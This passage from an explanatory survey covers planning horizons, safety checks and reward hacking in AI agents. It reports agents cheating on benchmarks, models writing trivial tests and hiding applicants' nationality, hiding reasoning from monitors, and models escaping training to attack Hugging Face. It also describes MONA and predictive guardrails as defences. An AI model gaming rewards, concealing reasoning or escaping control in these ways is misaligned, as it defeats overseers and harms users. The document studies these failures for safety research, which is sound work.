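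Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and the gap also includes honest mistakes in combining features. The tests themselves got thinner, too, because larger tasks had about as many visible tests as small ones:

| Size of task | Average lines of code | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000–25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
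| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

The wider gap may therefore come from a weaker proxy as much as from a longer plan. Longer plans often have weaker proxies, since it is hard to write tests for every way the parts of a large program interact. More searching did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it. More capable models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated the gap entirely.

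*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) varied task length more directly, by chaining up to seven tasks so that each needed the results of the one before. Across 13 models, most of them released in 2025, reward hacking was rare in chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the design of the fifth task, the first that the grader judged by criteria the agent couldn't check for itself. Longer tasks may therefore lead to more reward hacking partly because they are more likely to include such a step. Each model was tested on only five chains of each length, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

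Harder versions of the tasks kept the same shortcuts, but successful honest runs typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models cheated more often on these versions. OpenAI's o3, for example, went from a cheating rate of 11.8% to 19.6%. Protecting the score had a larger effect than task length or difficulty. When Thaman restricted file access and made the grading stricter, the average cheating rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed.

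Long runs also give an agent time to find an exploit and repeat it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of earlier games and a hidden way to look up the answer. Two of the five models never used it. The other three often needed several games to find it, but then almost always used it again. If an agent had a 10% chance of finding such an exploit in each game and always used it afterwards, it would cheat in 10% of single games but, on average, in 41% of the games in a run of ten. This repeated cheating is a behavioural version of the persistent errors in the earlier calculation.

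Agents cheat at substantial rates on tasks that take hours, but most of the studies showing this have no matching short tasks for comparison. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found attempts to exploit the environment or the tests in 13.8% of 1,300 runs with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. The evaluation organisation METR reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people over eight hours. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gave a rate of 0.7% for o3 across a set of mostly different tasks. METR's two figures cover different models and count different runs, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of task length. In the 2025 tests, cheating was also over 43 times more common on a set of research tasks than on the main set, perhaps because the model could see the whole scoring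 function for the research tasks, though these were also harder.

Cheating can make an agent look far more capable on long tasks. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable.

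Some exploits now need a long set-up, like the robot's trip to the far end of the belt. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how OpenAI models spent over two months exploiting an internal software system during training, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. In July 2026 they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given. The early steps of such an attack earn no reward by themselves. Rogero also finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, but finds that they use more sophisticated methods.

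Together, these studies make it likely that proxies fail more often in long tasks, but none of them isolates the objective horizon by varying only how far ahead the same agent counts rewards. Language-model agents usually don't add up explicit rewards for each candidate plan, so any objective horizon they have comes largely from training.

### When the objective looks further than the safety check

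The two horizons interact even in a simple planner. Suppose it can choose between two plans. Plan A earns 1 per step. Plan B earns 0.5 per step for five steps and 3 per step after that, but at step 8 it causes serious harm that the objective doesn't count.

With a five-step objective, A scores 5 and B scores 2.5, so the planner chooses A. With a ten-step objective, A scores 10 and B scores 2.5 + 15 = 17.5, so the planner prefers B. A five-step safety check run at the start misses the harm in B, which occurs three steps after the last step the check covers.

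If the planner carries out one step at a time and replans, the check moves forward with it:

| Steps already taken | Steps the check covers | Finds the harm at step 8? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–5 | No |
| 1 | 2–6 | No |
| 2 | 3–7 | No |
| 3 | 4–8 | Yes |

Replanning therefore prevents the harm only if the planner can still abandon B after three steps. If the second step takes a robot down a ramp it can't climb back up, and the only way forward leads to the harm, the check detects the harm too late. In general, if the harm comes at step T and the last chance to abandon the plan is after c steps, the safety horizon must be at least T − c steps. Here, the planner needs a six-step check if it can turn back only until the end of step 2, and an eight-step check if it can't turn back once it has started.

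Replanning less often requires a longer check. If the planner replans every two steps, it checks steps 3 to 7 after step 2 and doesn't check again until after step 4. If the last exit is after step 3, it would miss its chance to leave, even though a planner that replanned at every step would catch the harm in time. Replanning every r steps can lengthen the required safety horizon by up to r − 1 steps.

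Even when the planner can turn back, it may waste a lot of time. If it abandons B after three steps and can switch directly to A, it earns 8.5 over ten steps instead of 10. But if turning back returns it to the starting point, B will again score higher than A on the ten-step objective and pass the five-step check. Unless the planner records why it turned back, it could repeat the first three steps of B indefinitely and never reach the higher rewards or A.

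### Setting the two lengths together

The example gives a different result for each combination of horizons:

| | Five-step check | Ten-step check |
|---|---|---|
| Five-step objective | Chooses A | Chooses A |
| Ten-step objective | Starts B, may find the harm too late | Rejects B, chooses A |

When the objective and the safety check both have short horizons, the planner can still run into harm just beyond them, but only by accident. If the objective extends well past the check, the planner also optimizes for rewards in the unchecked part of the plan. When those rewards tend to come with harm, it will tend to choose harmful plans. How many steps the objective extends past the check can therefore matter as much as the length of either horizon.

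Designers can close the gap by checking further ahead or by shortening the objective. A longer check works only if the predictions are still good enough at step 8. Otherwise the planner may reject A as well as B, or accept B because its harm is too uncertain to detect. Shortening the objective doesn't require better predictions, but it also makes the planner reject harmless plans that otherwise resemble B. If B were safe, a planner with a five-step objective would earn 10 over ten steps instead of 17.5.

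A compromise is to count rewards beyond the safety check at a reduced weight w. In the example, B scores 2.5 + 15w and A scores 5 + 5w, so the planner chooses A when w is below 0.25. This reduces the influence of distant rewards without ignoring them, but the right weight depends on how large they are. At the same weight, a large enough increase in B's reward after step 5 would make the planner choose B again.

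A large gap isn't always dangerous. Perseverance's goal lies far beyond the ground it checks, but the rover can stop almost at once, and reaching the goal is close to what its operators want. When actions are hard to reverse, or the objective is easier to exploit, the designer has more reason to keep the objective within the checked part of the plan. Alternatively, the designer can require the planner to have a checked fallback after each part of the plan it carries out. This would stop the planner at the top of the ramp even if it had not yet detected the harm below.

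### The case against short objectives

A short objective is also a proxy, and can be a worse one than a long objective. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 per step while it works, its battery lasts 20 steps, and a recharge takes six steps in which it earns nothing. A recharge never increases the total reward over the next five steps, so a robot with a five-step objective will work until its battery is flat and earn 20 in total. If it went to recharge each time it had one step of battery left, it would earn 76 in 100 steps. The safety check might never rule out the five-step robot's plan, because stopping with a flat battery in an empty corridor doesn't cause a collision.

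Short-term objectives also leave out lasting damage. An irrigation system that maximises this week's crop growth gives no weight to next year's water table. An objective that counted ten years of harvests would reward protecting it. A recommendation system that maximises the next click may score well by showing misleading headlines, even if they drive people away over a month. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite clickbait as a harm of optimising for engagement. Counting whether people return would discourage some clickbait, but the system might then learn to make people dependent.

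The choice between a short and a long objective therefore depends on which error is larger, what the short one leaves out or what the long one allows the planner to exploit. Long objectives are easier to defend when the measure is hard to manipulate, such as the amount of water in a well that the system can't tamper with, while short ones are easier to defend when people can judge each step well, including its likely later effects. MONA, a method for training AI systems, relies on people judging steps in this way.

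### The safety score is a proxy too

The safety check relies on a measurement, such as predicted clearance or probability of harm, which can be wrong in the same ways as the objective. A planner that tries many plans may find one that passes because of an error in the check.

Suppose the predicted clearance has a Gaussian error and the check requires a margin of 3.09 standard deviations. A plan that would just touch the hazard then has a 0.1% chance of passing the check. If the planner tries 1,000 such plans and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. To keep that chance at 0.1%, the margin would have to be about 4.75 standard deviations. But if all the plans go near the same hazard and rely on the same estimate of its position, their errors are related, so the plans will mostly pass or fail together and trying more of them adds little risk.

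How hard the planner searches for such errors depends on the objective. If dangerous plans score no better than safe ones, the planner will usually find a safe plan near the top of its list and stop. If dangerous plans score higher, for example because the fastest route cuts every corner, they will fill the top of the list, and the check will have to reject them one after another. A longer objective horizon can make this worse by adding more plans and more distant rewards to pursue.

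Maximising the safety score doesn't solve this problem. If a planner picks the plan that looks safest, the calculation for the best-scoring plan applies again, and the score will on average overestimate that plan's safety. Training against the score can be worse, because the system may learn to produce errors in the score instead of finding them by chance. Rogero gives the example of monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of reward hacking. When developers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models could learn to hide their reasoning while continuing to hack.

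A second check with independent errors, which the planner can't use in its search, makes such plans much harder to find. If each check passes a dangerous plan 0.1% of the time, both pass it one time in a million, and 1,000 dangerous plans have only about a 0.1% chance of including one that passes both. But with ten choices per step, there are a million six-step plans. If they were all dangerous and the planner could submit them all, the chance that at least one would pass both checks would again be 63%.

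## Training a system to optimise one step at a time

A system trained by reinforcement learning may never compare plans when it acts, but its training still has an objective horizon. Ordinary training credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so a system can learn to take a step that earns nothing itself but makes later rewards possible. MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval") cuts this horizon to a single step. It replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The overseer can be a person or another AI model. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed the method in *MONA* as a defence against multi-step reward hacking, in which an exploit needs at least two steps and no step is worth taking without the others.

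### Which rewards count towards an action

Let s be the current state, a the action, r₀ the reward for that action, and r₁, r₂ and so on the rewards for later steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + ...

MONA instead looks for the policy that maximises:

r₀ + A(s, a)

Here, A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Leaving out the later rewards is the same as setting the discount factor γ to zero.

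Ordinary training would reward the warehouse robot for its two-minute drive to the far end of the conveyor belt, because the drive lets it earn points later by reloading parcels. The drive itself earns no points, so under MONA its only reward is the overseer's approval. An overseer who sees no reason for the drive will prefer that the robot load the next parcel, even without knowing that the exploit exists.

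Approval also partly makes up for the short-sightedness of a short objective. A delivery robot that counts only the next few rewards never recharges its battery, but an overseer who knows about batteries can approve of a trip to the charger.

A step ends when the system receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could use to choose its next action. In a conversation, a step is usually one reply, however long. For an agent that uses the web, a step may be a single request.

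Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives a system an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, the incentive covers only each action's immediate result, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, so a system can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current step.

### Writing tests and then code

The paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the first two, both methods used the same reward for each step and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first step.

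In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The team measured true performance with separate, better tests. The model was already good at such problems, so the team told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training.

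The exploit was to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model typically wrote the same test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA-trained model wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs per method, ordinary training gave higher scores than MONA on the model's own tests but much lower ones on the separate tests. The paper plots these scores but does not give the numbers.

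The result may depend on the grader. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, Filan (2025) pointed out that ten trivial tests can be just as correct as ten good ones. A grader that judged only correctness would give a MONA-trained model no reason to prefer the good tests. Lindner replied that the grader probably also favoured thorough tests, much as a human reviewer would find ten identical tests odd. The team did not run a version that rewarded only correctness.

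### Loan decisions and hidden nationality

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. It earned 1 for each decision that matched the label and lost 1 for each that didn't. The team built the data so that the label was "accept" for every Welsh applicant and "reject" for every English one, while the applicant's cash flow predicted the label only 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that used it could reach 1. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary.

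Ordinary training brought the score close to 1, although the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The model had learned to describe the finances of English applicants in more doubtful terms. When the team changed only an applicant's nationality, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA-trained model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. Its lower score was better because the team wanted decisions that ignored nationality.

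The monitor contributed little to the concealment. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinarily trained model still hid nationality in the tone of the summary. The team thinks the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

Filan asked why the MONA-trained model hadn't learned to pick up accidental traces of nationality in its own summaries, since the method rewards doing so in the second step. Lindner suggested the training may have been too weak, in which case stronger training might bring the problem back.

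### Blocking a camera

The third task has longer episodes. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per move, so it can nearly double its score by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The approval for each move is the reward that an expert who always stops at one box would go on to earn from the new position.

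Suppose the intended route takes 6 moves and the exploit takes 15. The intended route earns 0.94 and the exploit earns 1.85, so ordinary training favours the exploit. Under MONA, the first move of the intended route scores −0.01 plus an approval of 0.95, since the expert would need five more moves. If a move towards blocking the camera leaves the expert with seven moves to go, it scores −0.01 plus 0.93. The agent takes the intended route because the moves that set up the second reward get no credit for it.

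In a version with neural networks, ordinary training led to the exploit 91.5% of the time and to the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports these rates from data released by the original team, so they confirm the published result but aren't an independent replication. MONA also trained the exploit out of an agent that initially used it every time, so the method does more than keep an agent from discovering exploits.

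The team then lengthened the horizon over which the agent counted rewards, from 1 move to the full 50. With perfect approval, the exploit appeared once the horizon was long enough for the agent to connect blocking the camera with the extra reward. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the exploit appeared only at longer horizons. With random errors in the approval, an agent with a very short horizon often failed at the task, but a somewhat longer horizon made up for the errors. Lindner told Filan that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 moves still gave good behaviour. In practice, developers won't know how many steps an undiscovered exploit needs, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

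### What the approval may depend on

The overseer can use the system's own explanation, expert research or another model's judgement, but not what happens after the action. If the overseer waited for the later rewards and set A(s, a) to γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ..., MONA's objective would be the same as the ordinary one, and training would again credit the warehouse robot's drive for those rewards.

Using simulated outcomes can also bring back an exploit. In another version of the loan task, the team gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and based the approval on the copy's decision. The model being trained learned to slant its summaries so that the copy's decisions followed nationality, even though the copy was never trained.

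Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, here in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| What the overseer does | Exploits it could still reward |
|---|---|
| Predicts how it would finish the task itself | Few, but it also rejects plans it couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the system continues | Those whose first step looks useful |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Those the predictor foresees but doesn't explain |
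| Finishes the task itself in a simulator | Those it might complete without realising |
| Lets the system finish the task in a simulator | Any that work in the simulator |
| Lets the system finish the task in the real world | Any that ordinary training would reward |

They expect the second option to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often judge a plan they couldn't have thought of or carried out. The third shows how a better forecast can make training less safe. Traders in a prediction market might notice the slanted wording of a loan summary and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve of the summary without learning why it would score well.

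### Exploits within a single step

MONA does not prevent an exploit that fits in one step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long programs, rather than MONA, removed the incentive to do this. Another one-step exploit is a chatbot flattering its user in a single reply.

*MONA*, a blog post about the method by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, argues that such exploits are easier to find and usually less harmful. A single step gives the system fewer ways to tamper with its evaluation and less opportunity to reach situations that people don't understand. This depends on the step being short, because a system that could write and run a large program in one step would have much more room for an exploit.

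The post also says the method offers no guarantees. MONA removes a training incentive, but a system might still acquire long-term goals in some other way and choose a step that commits it to pursuing them. The first step towards an exploit might also happen to look good to the overseer.

A longer horizon doesn't always give better results. In an example from the paper, one path has rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another has −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts one step chooses the first path, which is the better one, but only by luck. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with 9 and chooses the second path. An agent that counts all three compares 91 with −91 and chooses the first.

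### The cost of steps the overseer can't understand

If approval equals the later reward that the best possible policy would earn, MONA finds the policy that earns the most measured reward. If approval equals the later reward that a particular expert would earn, MONA earns at least as much as the expert, because it can replace any of the expert's actions with one that is forecast to earn more. Both results assume perfect optimisation. MONA can therefore do better than imitation, but ordinary training will usually earn more measured reward.

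The paper's example of what MONA could lose is move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later called it brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have trained AlphaGo not to play it. Filan doubted this was the best example, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He thought some opening moves found by Go programs were harder to judge, though about ten moves of lookahead often showed why they worked. To measure the loss, he proposed training a Go program with approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur, then seeing how far it surpassed its overseer.

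Collecting approval also takes a lot of resources. MONA saves some computation because it doesn't pass rewards back through long sequences, but Lindner thought producing the forecasts would probably use more resources than this saves.

The paper advised against using MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and patch most exploits. The exploit that OpenAI models developed over two months of training makes that advice look weaker. MONA would have given the exploit's early steps credit only if an overseer had approved of them. But the published tests of MONA are far simpler than such a training run, and Lindner said realistic tests were the follow-up work he most wanted to see.

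### Approval-directed and boxed agents

MONA builds on AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that picks the action its human operator would rate most highly "upon reflection". It contrasts this agent with one that maximises a utility function, which designers would have to specify correctly in advance. MONA turns the idea into a training objective that works with existing reinforcement learning methods.

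Other forms of human feedback resemble this method. Developers who train a chatbot on ratings of single replies are already optimising one step at a time. Process supervision also rewards individual steps, but developers now usually add up those rewards and optimise the total. The ordinary training in the first two MONA experiments did the same, so its failures show that feedback on each step isn't enough if later rewards still count towards earlier actions.

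*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) limits an agent's horizon by running it on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator reads its text and gives it rewards. The episode ends when the operator leaves. The agent maximises only the current episode's rewards, and it can't affect the outside world until it has received all of them. Gaining power outside the room therefore can't increase those rewards.

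Unlike an agent trained with MONA, this agent plans over every step of an episode, so the argument doesn't rule out gaining reward by misleading the operator inside the room. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would, while asking the mentor for help less and less often. The proof requires the agent's hypotheses to include the true description of the world. The agent would therefore have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives, so nobody could build it as described.

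### A learned overseer

The approval in the camera task came from an expert trained on the true objective, which developers wouldn't have in practice. Heath replaced the expert with two simple classifiers trained on recorded runs. One estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it was part of the exploit. The approval was the difference between these probabilities.

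The best agent trained this way never used the exploit, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It had trained for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments ran for about a million, and most settings had only one run. An agent that has hardly learned to push boxes has little chance to exploit anything, so the lack of exploits is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The classifiers had also learned from examples of the exploit, which a MONA overseer isn't supposed to need.

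### Errors in the overseer's forecast

Under MONA, the overseer makes the long-range predictions instead of the optimiser, but the overseer's forecasts also get less accurate further into the future. Whether this helps depends on the kind of errors the overseer makes.

MONA may not help at all with random errors. Suppose each step offers ten choices and each step's score has a typical error of 0.1. A planner that picks the highest-scoring ten-step plan then loses at most about 2.1 in true value on average. Now suppose a system trained with MONA instead takes whichever of the ten actions an overseer rates highest at each step. If the overseer makes independent errors of the same size for every step it looks ahead, its forecast over the k remaining steps has a typical error of 0.1√k, and the average loss at that step is at most 0.1√k × √(2 ln 10). With fresh errors at every step, these limits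 add up to about 4.8 over ten steps. Both figures are only upper limits, but they give no reason to expect fewer ordinary mistakes from MONA.

Rare exploits are harder to find under MONA. A planner that searches all 10 million seven-step plans will almost certainly find a one-in-a-million exploit, but under MONA the system compares only 70 actions over seven steps. If the overseer greatly overrates one action in a million, the chance that those 70 include one is about 0.007%. The system also isn't rewarded for steering towards later situations in which the overseer makes more mistakes. Over a long training run, it could still find errors within single steps. After 10 million ratings, it would have encountered about ten greatly overrated actions, which training could reinforce.

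Systematic errors are more dangerous. Over ten minutes, the warehouse robot would score 60 by loading normally and 96 by driving to the far end of the belt and reloading parcels. An overseer who has never thought of reloading disapproves of the drive, expecting the robot to drive back and score only 36 in the six minutes left. An overseer who foresees the reloading also disapproves, because reloading does no useful work. But an overseer who accurately predicts the score without knowing how the robot will reach it rates the drive at 96, and the robot learns the exploit.

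Filan described this middle case as the main danger. For example, a person might correctly predict that a company set up by an AI system will make a profit, but not foresee that it will do so dishonestly. Lindner thought such errors were unlikely when people imagine the future for themselves, because they would rarely foresee the result without its cause, but he agreed that a prediction market could produce them. Who is right will depend on the task, and the experiments with random errors don't settle it.

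Some mistakes are easy to correct. A reply under the post by Farquhar and colleagues gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. If the overseer wrongly approves of opening the menu page, it can approve of going back at the next step. But the overseer can't correct a mistake that sends a rover into a crater. MONA also doesn't protect against harm that the overseer fails to foresee. An overseer that doesn't know a well responds to pumping months later may approve of every day's pumping.

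MONA is therefore most useful when a score has exploits that take several steps to set up and when the overseer can judge each step without seeing its results. It offers little for a game such as Go, where the rules define winning exactly, or for work where good steps make sense only in hindsight.

Lindner advises developers to choose the longest step in which the system couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. This resembles the rule for the length of a safety check. For example, developers might let a research agent work for an hour before judging its approach, instead of waiting a day for the result. Shorter steps leave less room for an exploit but require more forecasts. An eight-hour task needs 8 forecasts with one-hour steps and 480 with one-minute steps.

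## Checking the plans of language-model agents

A language-model agent works in much the same loop as a robot's planner, with actions such as a click or a line of code. But these actions vary much more in their consequences than the metres a rover drives. An agent may open forty files without changing anything and then delete a database with one command.

An agent also has no equivalent of a vehicle's stopping distance. It can stop between any two actions, but stopping doesn't recall a sent email or restore a deleted file, and it may leave a task half done. There are no equations of motion to predict how a website will behave. The agent's world model is usually a language model too, and it predicts the effect of a click or a command from what it learned about software in training. Its predictions can't account for a colleague who is editing the same file, or for instructions that somebody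 has hidden for the agent in a page it hasn't opened yet.

### What each kind of check can reveal

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was setting up a software project and tried to upgrade the computer's version of Python to get the code running. The upgrade solves the immediate problem, so a check of that action alone would probably pass it. But the package manager and other critical services depend on the old version, so the upgrade can break them, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the whole system. A check that predicts later consequences could catch this if its model includes the dependency. A review of the whole record would identify the cause with more certainty, but only after the damage had occurred.

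| What the check judges | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One proposed action | Commands that are plainly harmful or break a written rule | Delayed effects, and harm from several actions that are harmless separately |
| A predicted sequence | Delayed and combined effects, in time to prevent them | Whatever the model predicts wrongly, and outside events |
| The whole record afterwards | What the agent did, and the results so far | Effects that appear later; it also comes too late to prevent harm |

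A check can also combine the record so far with a forecast. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, trained a model to write a short summary of where a run seems to be heading, then judge from the record and the summary whether to block the next action. They tested it on three sets of tasks in which agents faced attacks or risky plans. Without a check, an average of 43% of the runs ended in harm. With the check, the average was 28% when the model could see the first quarter of each run, 17.5% when it could see half, 12.1% for three quarters and 7.2% for the whole run. A longer record provides more evidence but probably also more chances to intervene, and the test doesn't separate these effects.

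Removing the forecast at the time of judging raised the average failure rate from 7.2% to 12.3%, although a model trained to use forecasts may do unusually badly without one. Replacing the forecast with a summary of what really happened next lowered the rate only from 7.2% to 5.2%, so most of the remaining failures had causes other than poor foresight.

### How many clicks ahead to look

Few studies compare look-ahead lengths, and most of those measure how many tasks agents finish. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built WebDreamer, an early look-ahead system. At each step, a language model proposes several actions, describes how each would change the web page, and scores each predicted result as complete, on track or incorrect. The agent carries out the highest-scoring action, then replans from the real page.

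On 100 tasks on live websites, looking one step ahead raised the success rate from 26% to 37%. Looking two or three steps ahead also helped, but less. A longer prediction has to include the agent's own later actions, and the model tended to make up convenient actions that weren't available on the page it had just predicted. Paths from different first actions then all looked fairly promising, so the scores were less useful for choosing between them.

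*WebEvolver* (2025) trained its world model on an agent's own browsing. On 473 web tasks, the agent finished 42.5% without look-ahead, 46.2% with one step and 51.4% with two, and a third step brought diminishing returns. On a smaller set of 53 tasks, one step did better than two (28.3% against 24.5%), a difference of only about two tasks. A language model also graded the predicted pages, giving them 73 out of 100 at one step ahead, 52 at two and 45 at three. Even a rough prediction of the second page apparently helped rank the actions.

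Knowledge of the particular software seems to extend how far ahead an agent can usefully plan. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested what three language models knew about websites and desktop programs. The models correctly chose which of two screens would follow an action 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their complete plans matched the documented procedure in 50% to 65% of 40 tasks, but in 85% to 95% when they could consult tutorials. The researchers also varied the look-ahead from one to four steps. Success peaked at about three steps for their system, which looks up tutorials, but declined beyond two for WebDreamer, which doesn't. The two systems also simulate and score actions differently, so tutorials may not explain the whole difference.

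These best lengths of one to three steps cover very little of a long task. *WebWorld* (2026) also found only limited gains from look-ahead while an agent is working, and suggested that world models are more useful for producing training data.

### Whether prediction makes agents safer

Chen and colleagues designed *SafePred* to prevent harm as well as to finish tasks. It predicts the next screen after a proposed action and, separately, how that action would affect the rest of the task. The second prediction is a general description because Chen and colleagues consider step-by-step rollouts unreliable on websites that change or that attackers can alter. If either predicted outcome would break a safety policy, the agent receives advice on how to revise its plan and has to propose another action. *SeerGuard* (2026) does something similar for agents that operate phones, and also screens the user's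 instruction before the agent starts.

On 100 computer tasks, *SafePred* raised the share in which the agent complied with the policies from 87% to 99%, and the share that it finished from 22% to 35%. The evidence on delayed harm is weaker. In the 44 tasks with long-term risks, the agent complied in 41 without any check, in 41 with a check that made no forecasts, and in all 44 with *SafePred*. The agent also complied in all 44 when general safety instructions were added to its prompt, but it then finished only one of those tasks.

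In November 2026, Zhao, Liu and colleagues ran a broader test, reported in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They tested four language models with no predictions, with predictions on request, and with a compulsory check that blocked any action predicted to be unsafe. In office-style digital work, the compulsory check raised all four models' safety scores by 3 to 10 points out of 100. GLM-5.3-Flash gained the most, but its task completion fell by 8 points. In simulated household tasks, the compulsory check increased the share of tasks finished safely for only one model. It also used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) in the digital work and three times as many in the household tasks.

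Optional predictions did little. In the digital work, agents requested a prediction in 25% to 47% of runs and usually changed their next action afterwards, but at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one. Better predictions might not have helped. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026), agents could first try actions in an exact copy of their simulated environment, but most of the models did slightly worse on average with this option than without it.

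Zhao and colleagues also altered the feedback from the compulsory check, to see whether its content mattered. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B in the digital work:

| Feedback | Safety score | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Normal verdict with an irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed verdict | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Actual result of trying the action in a separate copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

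The safety score was highest when the check reversed its verdicts, blocking actions it had predicted to be safe and allowing those it had predicted to be unsafe. The agent finished very little, so it had few chances to break a rule. This is another case of freezing, and a safety score means little without the completion rate. The last row is more relevant to the choice of horizon. Trying an action in a copy reveals its immediate result exactly, but this worked no better than predicting the result, because the agent still broke rules later in the run.

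In a separate test, seven models predicted which actions in recorded runs would break a rule. The predictions covered up to six actions in the digital work and three in the household tasks, including the current one. Several models found a much smaller share of the risky actions beyond the first action, even when their overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy can stay high despite these misses because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time.

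The decline wasn't steady, and some models recovered at longer range. The test was also harder than predicting consequences alone, since a model had to guess both what the recorded agent would do next and whether it would be safe. This is the only study described here that compares look-ahead lengths for safety. Because it used recordings, it can't show which length would make a working agent safest.

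### What a 27-hour time horizon implies

METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. To estimate it, METR times people on a range of tasks, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against task length. The time horizon doesn't measure how far ahead the agent plans or how far ahead a safety check looks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

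A half chance of success is too low for most work, so users need to know what length of task an agent can complete more reliably. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If T is the time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

P = 0.5^(t/T)

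With T at 27 hours, this gives 80% success on tasks of about 8.7 hours and 99% on tasks of about 23 minutes.

METR's figures for 80% success are much lower than the constant-rate model predicts. In February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%, while the constant-rate model predicts 4.7 hours for 80%. For GPT-4, METR's figures were 4 minutes for 50% success and 37 seconds for 80%, while the constant-rate model predicts 77 seconds for 80%.

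Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts Gus Hamilton's analysis, in which the failure rate falls as a task continues. The formula becomes P = 0.5^((t/T)^k), with k about 0.6 for AI agents. It gives 36 seconds for GPT-4, very close to METR's figure, but 2.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, about twice METR's.

| Chance of success | Task length, constant failure rate | Task length, falling failure rate |
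|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

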